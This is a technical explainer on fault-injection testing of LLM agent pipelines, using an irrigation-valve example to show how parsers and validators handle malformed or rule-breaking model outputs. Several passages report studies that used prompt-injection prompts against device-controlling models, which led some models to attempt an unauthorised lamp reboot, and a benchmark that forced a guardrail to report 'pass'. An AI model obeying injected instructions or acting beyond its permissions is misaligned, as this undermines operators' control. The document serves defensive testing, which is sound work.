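# Fault-Injection Testing of LLM Agent Pipelines: Malformed Outputs, Validators and Actuators

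## The pipeline under test, and what fault injection means

Fault injection is a testing method in which engineers deliberately put a fault into a system and record how the system responds. They have used it for decades on railway controls, operating systems and networks, but only recently on programs built around large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). In an LLM agent, the model's reply triggers an action, such as writing to a database, making a payment, running a motor or opening a valve. Ordinary code between the reply and the action is meant to block bad replies. A fault-injection test replaces the model's reply with a deliberately bad one and checks whether any action follows.

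### From a reply to an open valve

The agent pipeline is the chain of software between the model's reply and the component that acts on it. The reply takes one of two forms. In the simpler design, the model writes raw text and the program searches it for a command. In the other, the developer describes a set of functions to the model, and the model returns a tool call, with a function's name and arguments in separate fields. The model generates a tool call piece by piece, as it does prose, so the call can contain a wrong number or an invented function name.

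A parser turns the reply into data the program can handle, usually a record with named fields. The validator checks that record against a set of written conditions and decides whether it may proceed. If it may, the dispatcher selects the code for the command and runs it with the arguments. The actuator is whatever then changes something outside the pipeline, such as a database write or a valve. Real programs blur these stages. One library call may both parse and validate, and a dispatcher may be three lines of code. Describing the stages separately is still useful because each one can stop a bad output or let it through.

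A simple example is an irrigation agent that waters four beds, each with its own valve. The model receives soil readings and replies with one command, either "open" or "close". Both commands take a valve number from 1 to 4, and "open" also takes a duration in whole seconds from 1 to 600. These rules allow 2,404 different commands (4 × 600 openings and 4 closings). Fewer are allowed while a valve is open, because no other valve may open until it closes.

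Suppose bed 2 is dry, all the valves are shut, and the model replies:

```json
{"action": "open", "valve": 2, "seconds": 90}
```

This is a string of 45 characters until the parser turns it into a record with three fields. The validator checks that "open" is one of the two permitted actions, 2 is one of the four valves, and 90 is a whole number from 1 to 600. It then looks up the state of the valves and finds all of them shut, so the record passes. The dispatcher runs the opening routine with the values 2 and 90, and the valve driver (the code that controls the electrical output) sends current to valve 2 for 90 seconds. If the model had written 5 for the valve, the text would still have parsed, and the validator would have had to stop it. If the model had written "I'll give bed 2 a minute and a half", a gardener would have understood, but the parser would not have found the named fields it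 expects.

### The contract

The irrigation rules form a contract, meaning the written conditions that a model output must meet before the program may act on it. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) base an architecture for business software on this idea. Every action open to their agent has a typed contract that specifies the inputs and their types, the permissions, the validation logic and the code that carries out the action. Validation comes before any side effect. They list malformed or rule-breaking arguments as one of seven ways a model's mistake can cause damage. They also note that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, specifies how a model invokes a tool but not how to validate the arguments before the tool acts.

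A program can apply a contract before it calls the model, in the request, and after the reply. Before the call, the program decides which actions to offer. Sohail and Haider's system filters the list of actions by the user's permissions, so the model chooses only among actions this user may take. The irrigation program could likewise leave "open" off the list while a valve is open. In the request, the program gives the model the contract, either as instructions in words or as a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and their permitted values. Some model providers can enforce a schema while the model generates its reply. After the reply, the program checks it against the contract.

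A shorter menu and a schema make bad replies less likely, but only the check after the reply can stop one that arrives anyway. For example, the model may need several seconds to answer, and a gardener may open valve 4 by hand in the meantime. A command that satisfied the rule about open valves when the request went out would then break the contract on arrival. A fault-injection test discards the model's reply, so the menu and schema no longer offer any protection. This can seem unfair to a well-designed system, but the test is meant to show whether the check works without their help.

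Sohail and Haider tested such checks in 25 trials in a deployed business application. With all layers on, the agent completed 23 tasks and executed nothing unsafe; with safety layers off, it completed 17. They credit the difference partly to validation errors that identified what to correct. Twenty-five trials run by a system's own designers are weak evidence for any percentage. In two of the unsafe executions, the agent changed the wrong record, and the application's own checks allowed it because the user had the right to make the change and the request was well-formed. A contract checks only the conditions someone wrote into it, so "Open valve 3 for 90 seconds" can pass every irrigation rule even when bed 2 is the dry one.

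### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field that studies when people may justifiably rely on a system, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, words that everyday speech uses interchangeably. Its usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

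Suppose the irrigation validator checks that the valve number is a whole number, but its programmer forgot to check the upper limit. The missing check is a fault inside the pipeline, and it can stay dormant for years as long as the model only names valves 1 to 4. If the model then replies with valve 7, the reply is an external fault for the pipeline. Avižienis and colleagues call the missing check a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. The pipeline's memory now holds an approved command for a valve that doesn't exist, which is an error. Whether a failure follows depends on the driver. A driver that rejects unknown numbers leaves the garden dry, while one that wraps around from 4 to 1 opens valve 3.

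In the first garden, nothing moved even though the validator was broken. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach a system's external state. This is good for the garden but makes testing harder, because the tester has to find out which part of the chain stopped the error.

Failure also covers more than "water where there should be none". A validator that refuses a proper command for bed 2 also departs from correct service, and the plants suffer. A service can even fail while complying with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The wrong-bed command is a failure of this kind.

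Whether a wrong reply counts as a failure or a fault depends on where we draw the system boundary. A reply that names valve 7 is a failure of the model, but an external fault for the pipeline that receives it. Fault injection at the boundary between them means supplying that fault and observing whether an error and a failure follow in the pipeline.

### Where the method comes from

Mechanisms that protect against faults are awkward to test because they act only when something breaks. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) sets out a methodology for causing faults deliberately. The researchers used a tool named MESSALINE to inject physical faults at the circuit pins of prototypes that combined hardware and software, and they derived measures of dependability from the results. One of their two test objects was part of a computerised railway interlocking,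 the equipment that keeps signals and points from sending trains onto conflicting routes. The other was the communication system of Delta-4, a European research project. An interlocking is similar to the irrigation validator because both stand between a command and something that moves, and both must refuse a command that conflicts with the present state.

Later work injected faults at the software interface rather than in the circuit. In *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, Koopman, Sung and colleagues (1997) sent exceptional values through the ordinary calls programs use to request operating-system services, as a real program would send bad values. The Ballista project automated this approach. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) drew up short lists of test values, such as zero, minus one and the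 largest possible integer, for 20 data types and combined them into calls to 233 operating-system functions. The function that reads from a file takes three arguments, with 13, 15 and 16 test values, which makes 3,120 cases. On ten operating systems, between 42% and 63% of the functions tested crashed or hung on at least one case. Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira (2016) surveyed the literature in *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*. They describe the method as a way to anticipate worst-case scenarios that faulty software might cause, and trace its progress towards faults that resemble real ones.

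A test that feeds bad replies to a validator descends fairly directly from Ballista and has a similar practical motive. Natella, in work on the data that software components exchange, notes that vendors usually distribute off-the-shelf components only as binary code, which limits what a tester can alter inside them, and turns to the data at the interface instead. A commercial language model limits testers even more, because customers cannot edit it, but anyone who runs the pipeline can replace its reply.

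Ballista's tests also showed that one badly chosen value can hide the effect of another. On several of the operating systems, a request to write zero bytes returned normally whatever the other arguments were, so a test with zero length never exposed the crash that an invalid memory address would have caused. Kropp and colleagues therefore mixed valid values in with the exceptional ones. A test that sends an irrigation command with both an unknown action and valve 9 has the same problem, because the validator may reject the command for its action and never check the valve number.

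Ballista's standard of success carries over less well. Its specification was "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which a tester can apply to any function without knowing what the function is for. Kropp and colleagues had a category for calls that should have reported an error but silently didn't, though their tool could not detect them. These silent cases matter most in an agent pipeline. A program that opens valve 3 on a command for valve 7 neither crashes nor hangs, so the tester needs the contract to catch the error.

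### Why not wait for the model to fail?

The first reason to inject faults, rather than let the agent run and study its own mistakes, is that those mistakes may be rare. Suppose a model names a nonexistent valve once in 10,000 replies. An observer who watches 1,000 replies has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the mistake even once (1 − 0.9999^1000). If the mistake has to occur while another valve is open, and that valve is open one-twentieth of the time, the average wait grows to 200,000 replies, provided the two are independent. At one reply an hour, that is about 23 years. With injection, a tester can set the valves beforehand and supply the faulty reply in a moment.

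Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, give much the same reason for injecting faults into messages between agents: many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Their results add another reason, since an observer may miss a fault when it occurs. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong. The share was 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message's content. The study altered messages in transit and left the models' own replies untouched, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a bad reply would go unnoticed. Bad replies pose the same difficulty, though, because a shortened message can still look like a proper one.

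A live model's mistakes are also hard to reproduce. The same request can produce a different reply the next time, so an engineer who repairs the validator after an incident cannot rely on the model to repeat the mistake. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, avoids this problem by freezing the replies. Two models answered each of 24 constructed cases twice, and Xu replayed the resulting 96 replies to every version of an agent program, over 7,513 trials on each of two platforms, without calling a model again. When one version let through 100 of 100 actions with invalid authorisation and another let through none, the difference could not have come from variation in the models' replies. Xu injected crashes, lost responses and invalid permissions, not malformed replies, but fixed inputs offer the same benefit for both. The 96 replies contained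 only 42 distinct proposals, which suggests that asking a model repeatedly largely produces proposals the tester already has.

Different models also make different mistakes, and an operator can switch models by changing a line in a settings file. A log of bad replies records only the mistakes of the model that produced them, while a fixed set of injected replies tests the validator regardless of which model the pipeline uses.

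The price is that injection does not reveal how often bad replies occur. The chance that the agent does something wrong is a sum over all possible outputs x:

P(wrong action) = Σ P(x) × P(wrong action | x)

Fault injection shows what happens once a given output has arrived in a given state, which is the second factor. The first factor depends on the model and can be measured only by observing it. Kropp and colleagues stated explicitly that robustness testing does not aim to predict failure rates in normal operation. This limitation is often acceptable for a valve that must never open wrongly, because the owner wants to know that the validator will stop a bad command, not merely that no bad command has reached it yet.

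Whether the owner can learn that from the test depends on three questions. How does the tester make sure that the bad output reaches the validator and that the system starts in the intended state? What evidence would show that the command never reached the actuator, when a dry garden could also mean a broken valve and an empty log could mean the recorder was off? And if a hundred bad outputs have had no effect, how much does that show about the ones nobody tried?

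## Where to inject: the boundary between model and validator

A tester can swap in a bad value at several places in the pipeline, and the choice determines which code the test covers. Everything after the injection point runs on the bad value until some component stops it. Code before that point may run too, but the bad value replaces its result, so a fault there cannot affect the outcome. The table lists five places in the order data passes through them.

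| What the tester replaces | Code that runs on the bad value | Code the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP response of the model API | client library, parser, validator, dispatcher, driver | the model and any schema its provider enforces |
| Raw text of the reply | parser, validator, dispatcher, driver | the model and the client library |
| Parsed record | validator, dispatcher, driver | the model, the client library and the parser |
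| Validator's verdict | dispatcher, driver | everything up to and including the validator's checks |
| Tool's response | the program's next request to the model | the whole path of the command that called the tool |

### From the network response to the parsed record

An agent program usually calls its model by sending a request to the provider's web API, which returns an HTTP response. The response has a status code, such as 200 for success or 500 for a server error, and a body that contains the model's text or tool call. A client library unpacks the body and may repeat the request if the status code indicates an error. Replacing the whole response therefore tests nearly all the code that the operator runs. For example, a tester could send the irrigation program an error page instead of a command and see whether the library, the parser or the validator stops it.

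Replacing only the text is easier than imitating a complete response, but it omits the information that accompanies the text. Suppose the full reply would be a command to water bed 2 for 600 seconds, but the model reaches its length limit just before the last zero, so the reply ends in `"seconds": 60`. Model APIs usually report why the model stopped writing in a separate field, and a well-designed program discards any reply that reached the limit. A test that supplies only the shortened text never runs this check. It still runs the parser, and a parser that adds the missing bracket would produce a valid command to water the bed for only 60 seconds.

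Injecting a parsed record is easiest of all. The tester builds a record with valve 7, passes it to the validator and checks the answer, which takes a few lines of code and no network. The price is that every fault in the parser stays hidden. Suppose the irrigation parser takes the first group of curly brackets it finds, and the model replies:

```
Bed 4 would need {"action": "open", "valve": 4, "seconds": 600}, but it is already wet.
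{"action": "open", "valve": 2, "seconds": 90}
```

The parser passes on the command for valve 4. The command meets every rule, so the validator approves it and a wet bed gets ten minutes of water. No injected record could have exposed this fault, because the record is valid and the mistake lies in how the parser selected it. Tests that start from a record also miss a program that catches the parser's error and carries on with the last command it received, because they never trigger that error. Given the reply "I'll give bed 2 a minute and a half", such a program would repeat the previous watering.

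Injecting text tests the parser and the validator together. Injecting an already parsed record skips the parser, so no number of record tests can find a parser fault. Record tests can also raise false alarms, because a record in memory can hold values, such as a date object, that JSON, the text format of the irrigation commands, cannot express. If the validator crashes on such a value, the tester has found a weakness that no model reply can trigger through this parser.

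Records are still worth injecting, because a parser can also hide faults in the validator. If the parser discards numbers above 4, a text that names valve 7 never tests the validator's upper limit, and a missing limit goes unnoticed until someone rewrites the parser. A tester can send each bad command twice, once as text and once as a record. If the pipeline blocks the text but approves the record, the parser is blocking a command that the validator should reject.

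### AgentChaos

*AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, accepted at the software-engineering conference ASE 2026) injects faults into the HTTP responses of the model API. According to the project page, the tool wraps the send function of httpx, a Python library for web requests, while the agent is running. The request still goes to the real model, and the wrapper alters the response before passing it on, so the agent's own code needs no changes. A program that makes its requests with another library would bypass the wrapper and run without injected faults.

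The tool has six types of fault: server error, timeout, empty reply, shortened reply, garbled characters and wrong format. Each can affect the reply's text or its tool call. The tool's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, defines four schedules for these faults. A single fault affects only the first matching model call, and a persistent fault affects every matching call. An intermittent fault affects each call with probability 0.3, and a burst affects the first three. Combining the types, targets and schedules gives 48 configurations (6 × 2 × 4). Nine more vary the position of the fault in the run. The last eight are compound scenarios, such as one that shortens the text and also sets the field that reports a length limit. The irrigation program's check on that field would run in this scenario.

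The package page reports the damage as a loss in pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves at the first attempt. The tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, MapCoder, which passes work from planner to coder to debugger, lost between 34 and 49 percentage points depending on the test, averaged over the fault configurations. Three systems whose agents converse, debate or work in repeated rounds lost between 7 and 25 points, likely because a later round can correct a bad reply, whereas a linear pipeline passes it to the next agent.

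Of the four schedules, persistent injection did the most damage, with losses of up to 62.39 points. But *AgentChaos* also reports a loss of up to 83.87 points for a single fault early in a pipeline. A persistent fault also affects the early call, so the two figures are probably maxima over different groupings of the results and should not be compared directly.

The project page goes further, claiming that the four systems rank in the same order under all four models tested, and concludes that architecture, not the model, determines robustness. Its own figures for HumanEval, a programming test, support only part of this. MapCoder comes last under every model, losing 46 to 49 points, but MAD, the debating system, loses the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2.

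None of these numbers measure whether a validator works, because pass@1 counts an agent that halts safely on a shortened reply as a failure, just like an agent that carries out half a command. AgentChaos gives the irrigation tester an injection point and a set of schedules, but the tester has to add a recorder at the valve.

The tester should also check what each fault changes. In the package page's sample trace, the server-error fault reaches the agent as a sentence about an HTTP 500 error, in the field where the model's text normally appears. If the status code stays at 200, the client library's retry code never runs and the sentence goes straight to the parser, so the fault only replaces the model's raw text.

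### Injection after the validator

A tester can also let the validator run and then overwrite its verdict. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in AgentChaosBench, a benchmark from a different team than AgentChaos. Its interceptors sit between an agent and its tools, its model, its guardrails (checks that block policy-violating requests) and other agents. One of its ten fault types forces a guardrail to report "pass" for a request it should block. In the garden, the tester would force a "pass" for valve 7 and watch whether the driver refuses it. This tests the second line of defence well but doesn't test the validator.

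Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise such faults afterwards from the logs. They collected 275 traces from five applications, 25 of them without a fault, and removed the markers of injection before giving them to the models to diagnose. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of cases. The bypassed guardrail remained almost undetectable, even when the model could compare the trace with a fault-free run of the same input. Operators therefore probably can't rely on a model to notice from the logs that a validator has stopped blocking.

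Several fault injectors act later still, on the response that a tool returns to the agent. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes tool responses before they reach the agent. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2026) likewise places an injector between agent and tools to imitate tools that hang, crash or return subtle errors. MCP-Injector, described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), does the same for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. To inject a fault into the content of a response, MCP-Injector forwards the call to the real tool and then alters the response, so if the call opened a real valve, water would already be running when the fault began.

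Suppose the driver reports "valve 2 opened for 90 seconds" and the injector changes this to "valve 2 did not respond". The model may order the watering again, in which case bed 2 gets 180 seconds of water in total. Both commands met the contract, so the validator correctly approved them. This tests how the agent handles a false report.

Agents handle such reports rather badly. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, switching on MCP-Injector cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter one. The five agent configurations in *AgentCheck* mostly coped when a tool failed openly. Their average pass rates were between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for the four faults of this kind, but between 4.2 and 5.2 for the four that degraded the data. These results are useful for choosing an agent, but they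 would be the same if the pipeline had no validator.

Injecting ahead of the model also gives the tester less control over the test. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave agents false information in tool responses over 1,191 runs and examined when the agents received evidence that contradicted it. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and received the contradicting evidence at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in 27. The timing depended on the agent's choice of next step, so one fault case could produce quite different tests. Replacing the model's reply avoids this, because the agent has no step to choose before the fault reaches the validator.

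### Prompting a model until it errs

In elicitation, a tester tries to provoke bad outputs from a real model with misleading or hostile requests, instead of writing the outputs directly. People easily confuse this with injection because both end with a bad command at the validator, but in elicitation the model still determines what the validator receives.

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a protocol through which models can operate small devices such as lamps and locks. A program called the Bridge checks every command against a description of the device, including the permitted ranges and the caller's permissions, before any data goes to the device. To test the protocol, Yang gave five models a lamp with three functions (set the brightness, set a text label, reboot) and 60 prompts designed to cause trouble, ten in each of six categories. Each model attempted each prompt three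 times, and the resulting 900 requests yielded 675 usable tool calls. Yang ran each of these calls through the validators of four protocols.

The prompts for bad numbers mostly failed to produce any. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200 on a scale that ends at 100, the models overwhelmingly sent 100. The new protocol ended up rejecting only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the category for confused units. Taken alone, 11% looks like a leaky check. But the rejection rate is a product of two factors:

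share of calls rejected = share of calls that are bad × share of bad calls rejected

A check that rejects 11% of calls may have caught every bad call, or it may have missed half of them if 22% were bad. Yang attributes the low rate to the models, which had corrected most of the numbers themselves. That is surely the main reason, but it also means the range check had few bad values to catch. Injection avoids this problem because the tester can send an out-of-range value directly, such as a brightness of 200. Yang ran a similar test separately on hardware, with thirteen prepared cases that included a range rejection and an unknown command. All thirteen passed on two circuit boards.

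Eliciting bad commands from the models worked much better for permissions. The five models sent 138 commands to reboot the lamp, which the caller had no permission to do. The new protocol rejected all 138, while plain MCP let them all through because its schemas don't represent a caller's permissions. This result is informative because the check had real bad commands to reject.

The study also found a kind of bad output that its designer hadn't anticipated. One category used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. In 153 of the 160 resulting calls, the models copied the attack text into the lamp's label instead of obeying it. Yang's protocol had no way to limit the length or pattern of a text field at the time, so these calls passed. After Yang added both limits, the protocol rejected 118 of the 153, plus the seven calls in which a model did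 try to reboot the lamp, for a total of 78% of the category. (A figure caption still gives 50%, apparently from an earlier set of 295 calls.) Someone writing bad lamp commands by hand might well have tried many brightness values and never thought of the label.

The cases that the study left out matter just as much for a pipeline test. Yang excluded replies in which a model declined or answered in ordinary prose, as well as a sixth model that produced no parseable tool calls. At least 225 of the 900 requests therefore contributed nothing to the results. This is reasonable in a comparison of protocols, because a reply without a call contains nothing for a protocol to check, but in the irrigation pipeline a prose reply is a direct test of the parser.

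Engineers can also cause bad outputs by disturbing the hardware that runs the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports experiments in which malformed calls made up 2.3% to 61.4% of all tool calls, depending on the model. This method can produce many bad outputs to test with, but the tester cannot choose a particular mistake, such as a command to valve 7 while valve 4 is open.

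A tester can combine the two methods by provoking errors from several models, saving the full replies, including their prose and broken brackets, and replaying them as fixed cases, as Xu did. Yang's comparison already works this way from the parsed call onwards, since all four validators received the same 675 calls.

### The parts of an injector

An injector needs a trigger condition, a rule that selects which item to replace. In AgentChaosBench, the configuration names a boundary, a condition (which input and which call in the run) and the change to make. The condition should depend on as little as possible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the faults fired only when the agent called a particular tool. Although the researchers chose that tool from each task's known correct solution, the faults fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The irrigation tester can avoid this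 problem by setting the valves first and replacing the next reply.

The schedule determines how often the fault repeats, which matters because many programs query the model again after a rejection. Suppose the tester replaces one reply with a command for valve 7. The validator rejects it, the program retries, and the real model sends a proper command for bed 2. An automatic check that only detects whether water flows would then report a failure, even though the validator rejected the faulty command. With a persistent fault, every retry returns the command for valve 7, and the test shows whether the program ever stops retrying.

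Random fault schedules need a seed, a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable. In MCP-Injector, the same seed gives the same faults only if the agent also makes the same tool calls, so Iannillo and colleagues do not claim that whole runs repeat exactly. Some runs will also contain no faults by chance. If each call has a 0.3 probability of a fault, this happens in about 17% of five-call runs (0.7^5). A fixed list of bad replies needs no randomness and is usually the better choice for testing a validator.

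A pass-through mode keeps the injector in place but has it forward everything without adding faults, which shows whether the injector itself disturbs the pipeline. For example, an injector that unpacks each reply and writes it out again might turn 90 into 90.0, and a validator that requires an integer would then reject a valid command. MCP-Injector has such a mode, and its evaluation ran every task without the injector, with it in pass-through mode, and with faults. Across 18 statistical comparisons, the first two conditions did not differ significantly. The evaluation measured the effect of the faults against the pass-through runs, so any small disturbance from the injector would be present on both sides of the comparison.

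Each injected item also needs a tag so that the tester can find it in the logs, but the tag must be kept outside the item. If the tester adds a field such as `"test_id": 17` to the irrigation command, a strict validator will reject the command for its unknown field, and the test won't show whether the validator checks the valve number. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks the fault on the log entry for the affected step. Zhang and colleagues keep the information in a separate file because their diagnosing models must not have access to it. Either method works for a validator test, as long as the component under test cannot read the tag.

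The last part is a delivery record, which confirms that the bad item arrived. For every model call, *AgentChaos* stores the original reply, the replacement and a flag for whether it applied a fault, but this only records what left the injector. He et al. set a stricter standard and count a run as triggered only when the change has taken effect and the agent has received the faulty information. For the irrigation program, the equivalent is a log entry at the entrance to the parser or validator that matches the injected item character for character. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) adds a simple check before the run: the server reports which fault it has switched on, and the test program does not start if it is the wrong one. This catches a wrong setting but cannot confirm any single delivery.

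Undelivered faults are common enough to distort results. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues conducted with faults enabled, no fault fired, often because the agent answered without calling a tool. Excluding these runs raised the measured loss in task score from 60% to 67%. Undelivered faults also make a validator look better than it is, and this error is more dangerous because a bad command that never arrived leaves the valve shut, just like one that the validator blocked. If 12 of 100 bad commands never reach the validator, the tester may report 100 blocked commands after testing only 88.

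IntelligentDDS checks the traces after each task and drops the tasks in which the fault did not trigger. This can skew a comparison, since a fault set for the fifth model call triggers only in tasks with at least five calls, and those may be the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead kept every case, and when one did not show the expected sign of its fault, they traced the problem to the injector and repaired it. Repairing the injector is better for a fixed list of bad commands, because a dropped case might be the one the validator would have let through.

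## What to inject: malformed, out-of-contract and valid-but-wrong outputs

Bad outputs fall into three classes. A malformed output is one the parser cannot turn into the expected record. An out-of-contract output parses but breaks at least one condition of the contract. A valid-but-wrong output meets every condition but specifies the wrong action. For the irrigation agent, "I'll give bed 2 a minute and a half" is malformed, a command for valve 7 is out-of-contract, and a command for valve 3 is valid-but-wrong when only bed 2 is dry.

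Stated more exactly, let x be the text of the reply, s the state of the valves, and C(r, s) the contract's verdict on a record r in that state:

- malformed: parse(x) produces no record
- out-of-contract: parse(x) = r, and C(r, s) is false
- valid-but-wrong: parse(x) = r, C(r, s) is true, and r is not the action the garden needs

The same text can fall into a different class under a different parser, contract or valve state, so the tester has to specify all three before writing an expected result.

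### Borderline outputs

Suppose the model writes `"seconds": "30"`. This is well-formed JSON, but it is out-of-contract because the value is a string and the contract requires an integer. If the parser converts digit strings to integers as it builds the record, the validator receives the integer 30 and cannot detect the violation.

The value 30.0 is harder to classify, because JSON has only one kind of number. JavaScript's built-in parser turns 30 and 30.0 into the same value, so a validator that runs after it cannot distinguish them. Python's standard parser produces an integer for the first and a floating-point number for the second, so a validator that checks for Python's integer type will reject the second. JSON Schema, a common language for writing such contracts, counts 30.0 as an integer. Python also treats `true` as a kind of integer equal to 1, so a careless check for "an integer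 from 1 to 4" accepts `"valve": true`, and the pipeline opens valve 1.

Parsers disagree more dangerously when a name occurs twice:

```json
{"action": "open", "valve": 2, "valve": 7, "seconds": 90}
```

The JSON standard, edited by Bray (2017), *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, recommends unique names but does not require them. According to the standard, many parsers report only the last value of a repeated name, some report an error, and some return all the values. Hatlen (2017), in *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported a fourth behaviour in the MySQL database, which kept the first value and discarded the rest. The command above is therefore legal, out-of-contract or malformed depending on the parser.

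Duplicate names matter most when a pipeline parses the same text twice. Suppose the text gives the valve number as 2 and then as 7. The validator keeps the first value, approves valve 2 and forwards the original text to the valve driver, whose parser keeps the last value. The driver then receives a command for valve 7 that no validator has approved. A tester should also inject 7 followed by 2, which exposes the same fault when the validator keeps the last value and the driver keeps the first. Rejecting all duplicates is the safest rule, though it can break existing files. The security firm Bishop Fox describes developers who deliberately write a name twice, using the first value as a comment and relying on the parser to ignore it.

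Parsers also differ on text that isn't valid JSON, because the standard requires them to accept all valid JSON but lets them accept other forms too. Python's parser accepts `NaN` ("not a number") by default, while JavaScript's rejects it. A Python validator whose only check is to reject durations below 1 or above 600 lets NaN through, because both comparisons are false. A validator that accepts only durations from 1 to 600 blocks NaN.

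A strict parser treats a correct command inside a sentence, such as "Watering bed 2 now:" followed by the JSON object, as malformed, while a parser that searches the text for curly brackets accepts it. In its tests of JSON generation, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) similarly removes the code-block markers that models often put around JSON before it checks whether a reply is valid. A pipeline without that step would reject some of the replies the tests count as correct.

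Two commands in one reply are also malformed for a strict parser, because a JSON text contains exactly one value. A line-by-line parser produces two records. If they open valves 2 and 3, the second record breaks the rule about open valves only after the first has taken effect. A truncated object is malformed unless the parser adds the missing bracket, and then a duration that was cut off can pass as a legal value.

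The same output can be valid-but-wrong under one contract and out-of-contract under another. Suppose the model adds `"delay": 3600` to a command for bed 2, to start watering in an hour. The irrigation contract so far has no rule about unknown fields, and JSON Schema permits them unless the schema's author forbids them. A program that ignores the field waters the bed immediately, so the output is valid-but-wrong. If the owner adds a rule against unknown fields, the output is out-of-contract and the validator can stop it.

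The command "open valve 2 for 90 seconds" is legal when all valves are shut but out-of-contract when valve 4 is open, so a fault case includes the starting state as well as the injected text.

### Deriving fault cases from the contract

The owner has to decide whether the contract allows the borderline outputs before anyone can write a test. Suppose the owner of the irrigation agent decides that a reply must be a single JSON object with no surrounding text, no name may occur twice, unknown fields are forbidden, and numbers must be integers written without a decimal point. The tester can then go through the contract one condition at a time.

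The tester starts with a command that meets every condition, such as the one that opens valve 2 for 90 seconds. For each condition, the tester changes this command to break only that condition. If the pipeline accepts the changed command, the tester knows which check is missing. If a command broke two conditions, the tester could not tell which one caused a rejection, as Ballista's masked test values showed. A single edit can accidentally break a second condition. For example, changing "open" to "close" leaves a duration that a closing command must not have.

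Numeric limits need test values on both sides, because programmers often write "less than" when they mean "less than or equal to". For the duration, these values are 0, 1, 600 and 601 seconds. The validator must accept 1 and 600, since rejecting a legal value is also a fault.

The table applies this to opening commands. All valves start shut unless the row gives another state, and "rejected" means that no command reaches the actuator.

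| Case | Baseline with this change | Class | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | valid | valve 2 opens for 90 seconds |
| 2 | valve 1, 1 second | valid | valve 1 opens for 1 second |
| 3 | valve 4, 600 seconds | valid | valve 4 opens for 600 seconds |
| 4 | valve 0 | out-of-contract | rejected for valve range |
| 5 | valve 5 | out-of-contract | rejected for valve range |
| 6 | 0 seconds | out-of-contract | rejected for duration range |
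| 7 | 601 seconds | out-of-contract | rejected for duration range |
| 8 | duration `"90"` | out-of-contract | rejected for duration type |
| 9 | duration `90.0` | out-of-contract | rejected for duration type |
| 10 | valve `true` | out-of-contract | rejected for valve type |
| 11 | action `"flush"` | out-of-contract | rejected for unknown action |
| 12 | no duration | out-of-contract | rejected for missing field |
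| 13 | extra field `"delay": 3600` | out-of-contract | rejected for unknown field |
| 14 | none, but valve 4 is open | out-of-contract | rejected for valve state; valve 4 stays open |
| 15 | final bracket missing | malformed | rejected by parser |
| 16 | sentence in front of the object | malformed | rejected by parser |
| 17 | comma before the final bracket | malformed | rejected by parser |
| 18 | valve given twice, as 2 and then 7 | malformed | rejected by parser |
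| 19 | empty reply | malformed | rejected by parser |
| 20 | valve 3, while only bed 2 is dry | valid-but-wrong | valve 3 opens for 90 seconds |

Closing commands need a separate, shorter table. The tester should take the expected results from the contract, not from a trial run of the program, which would record any existing fault as correct behaviour. In case 18, for example, Python's standard parser silently keeps the last value of the duplicated key, so a program that relies on it would reject the command because the valve value is out of range. The valve stays shut either way, but the wrong rejection reason shows that the program doesn't detect duplicates and would accept the command if the two values were reversed.

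### Seven broken copies

Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, used the one-change method on an agent that writes investment briefings about 25 Korean listed companies. Its contract covers matters such as which sources an answer must use and which company it must concern. They took one scenario that passed every check and made seven copies, each with a single broken property:

- a required source claim was missing
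- the record named an unrelated company
- the log lacked a required field
- the answer left out the company's name
- the answer exposed internal identifiers
- one source link was invalid
- the response time exceeded the limit of 1.5 seconds

The unchanged original passed, and the validators caught all seven altered copies. Each copy was flagged only by the validator responsible for the property broken in it. Since the original passed, the validators don't reject everything. Since only the matching validator flagged each copy, the rejections weren't for some unrelated reason, which a count of seven out of seven would not show by itself.

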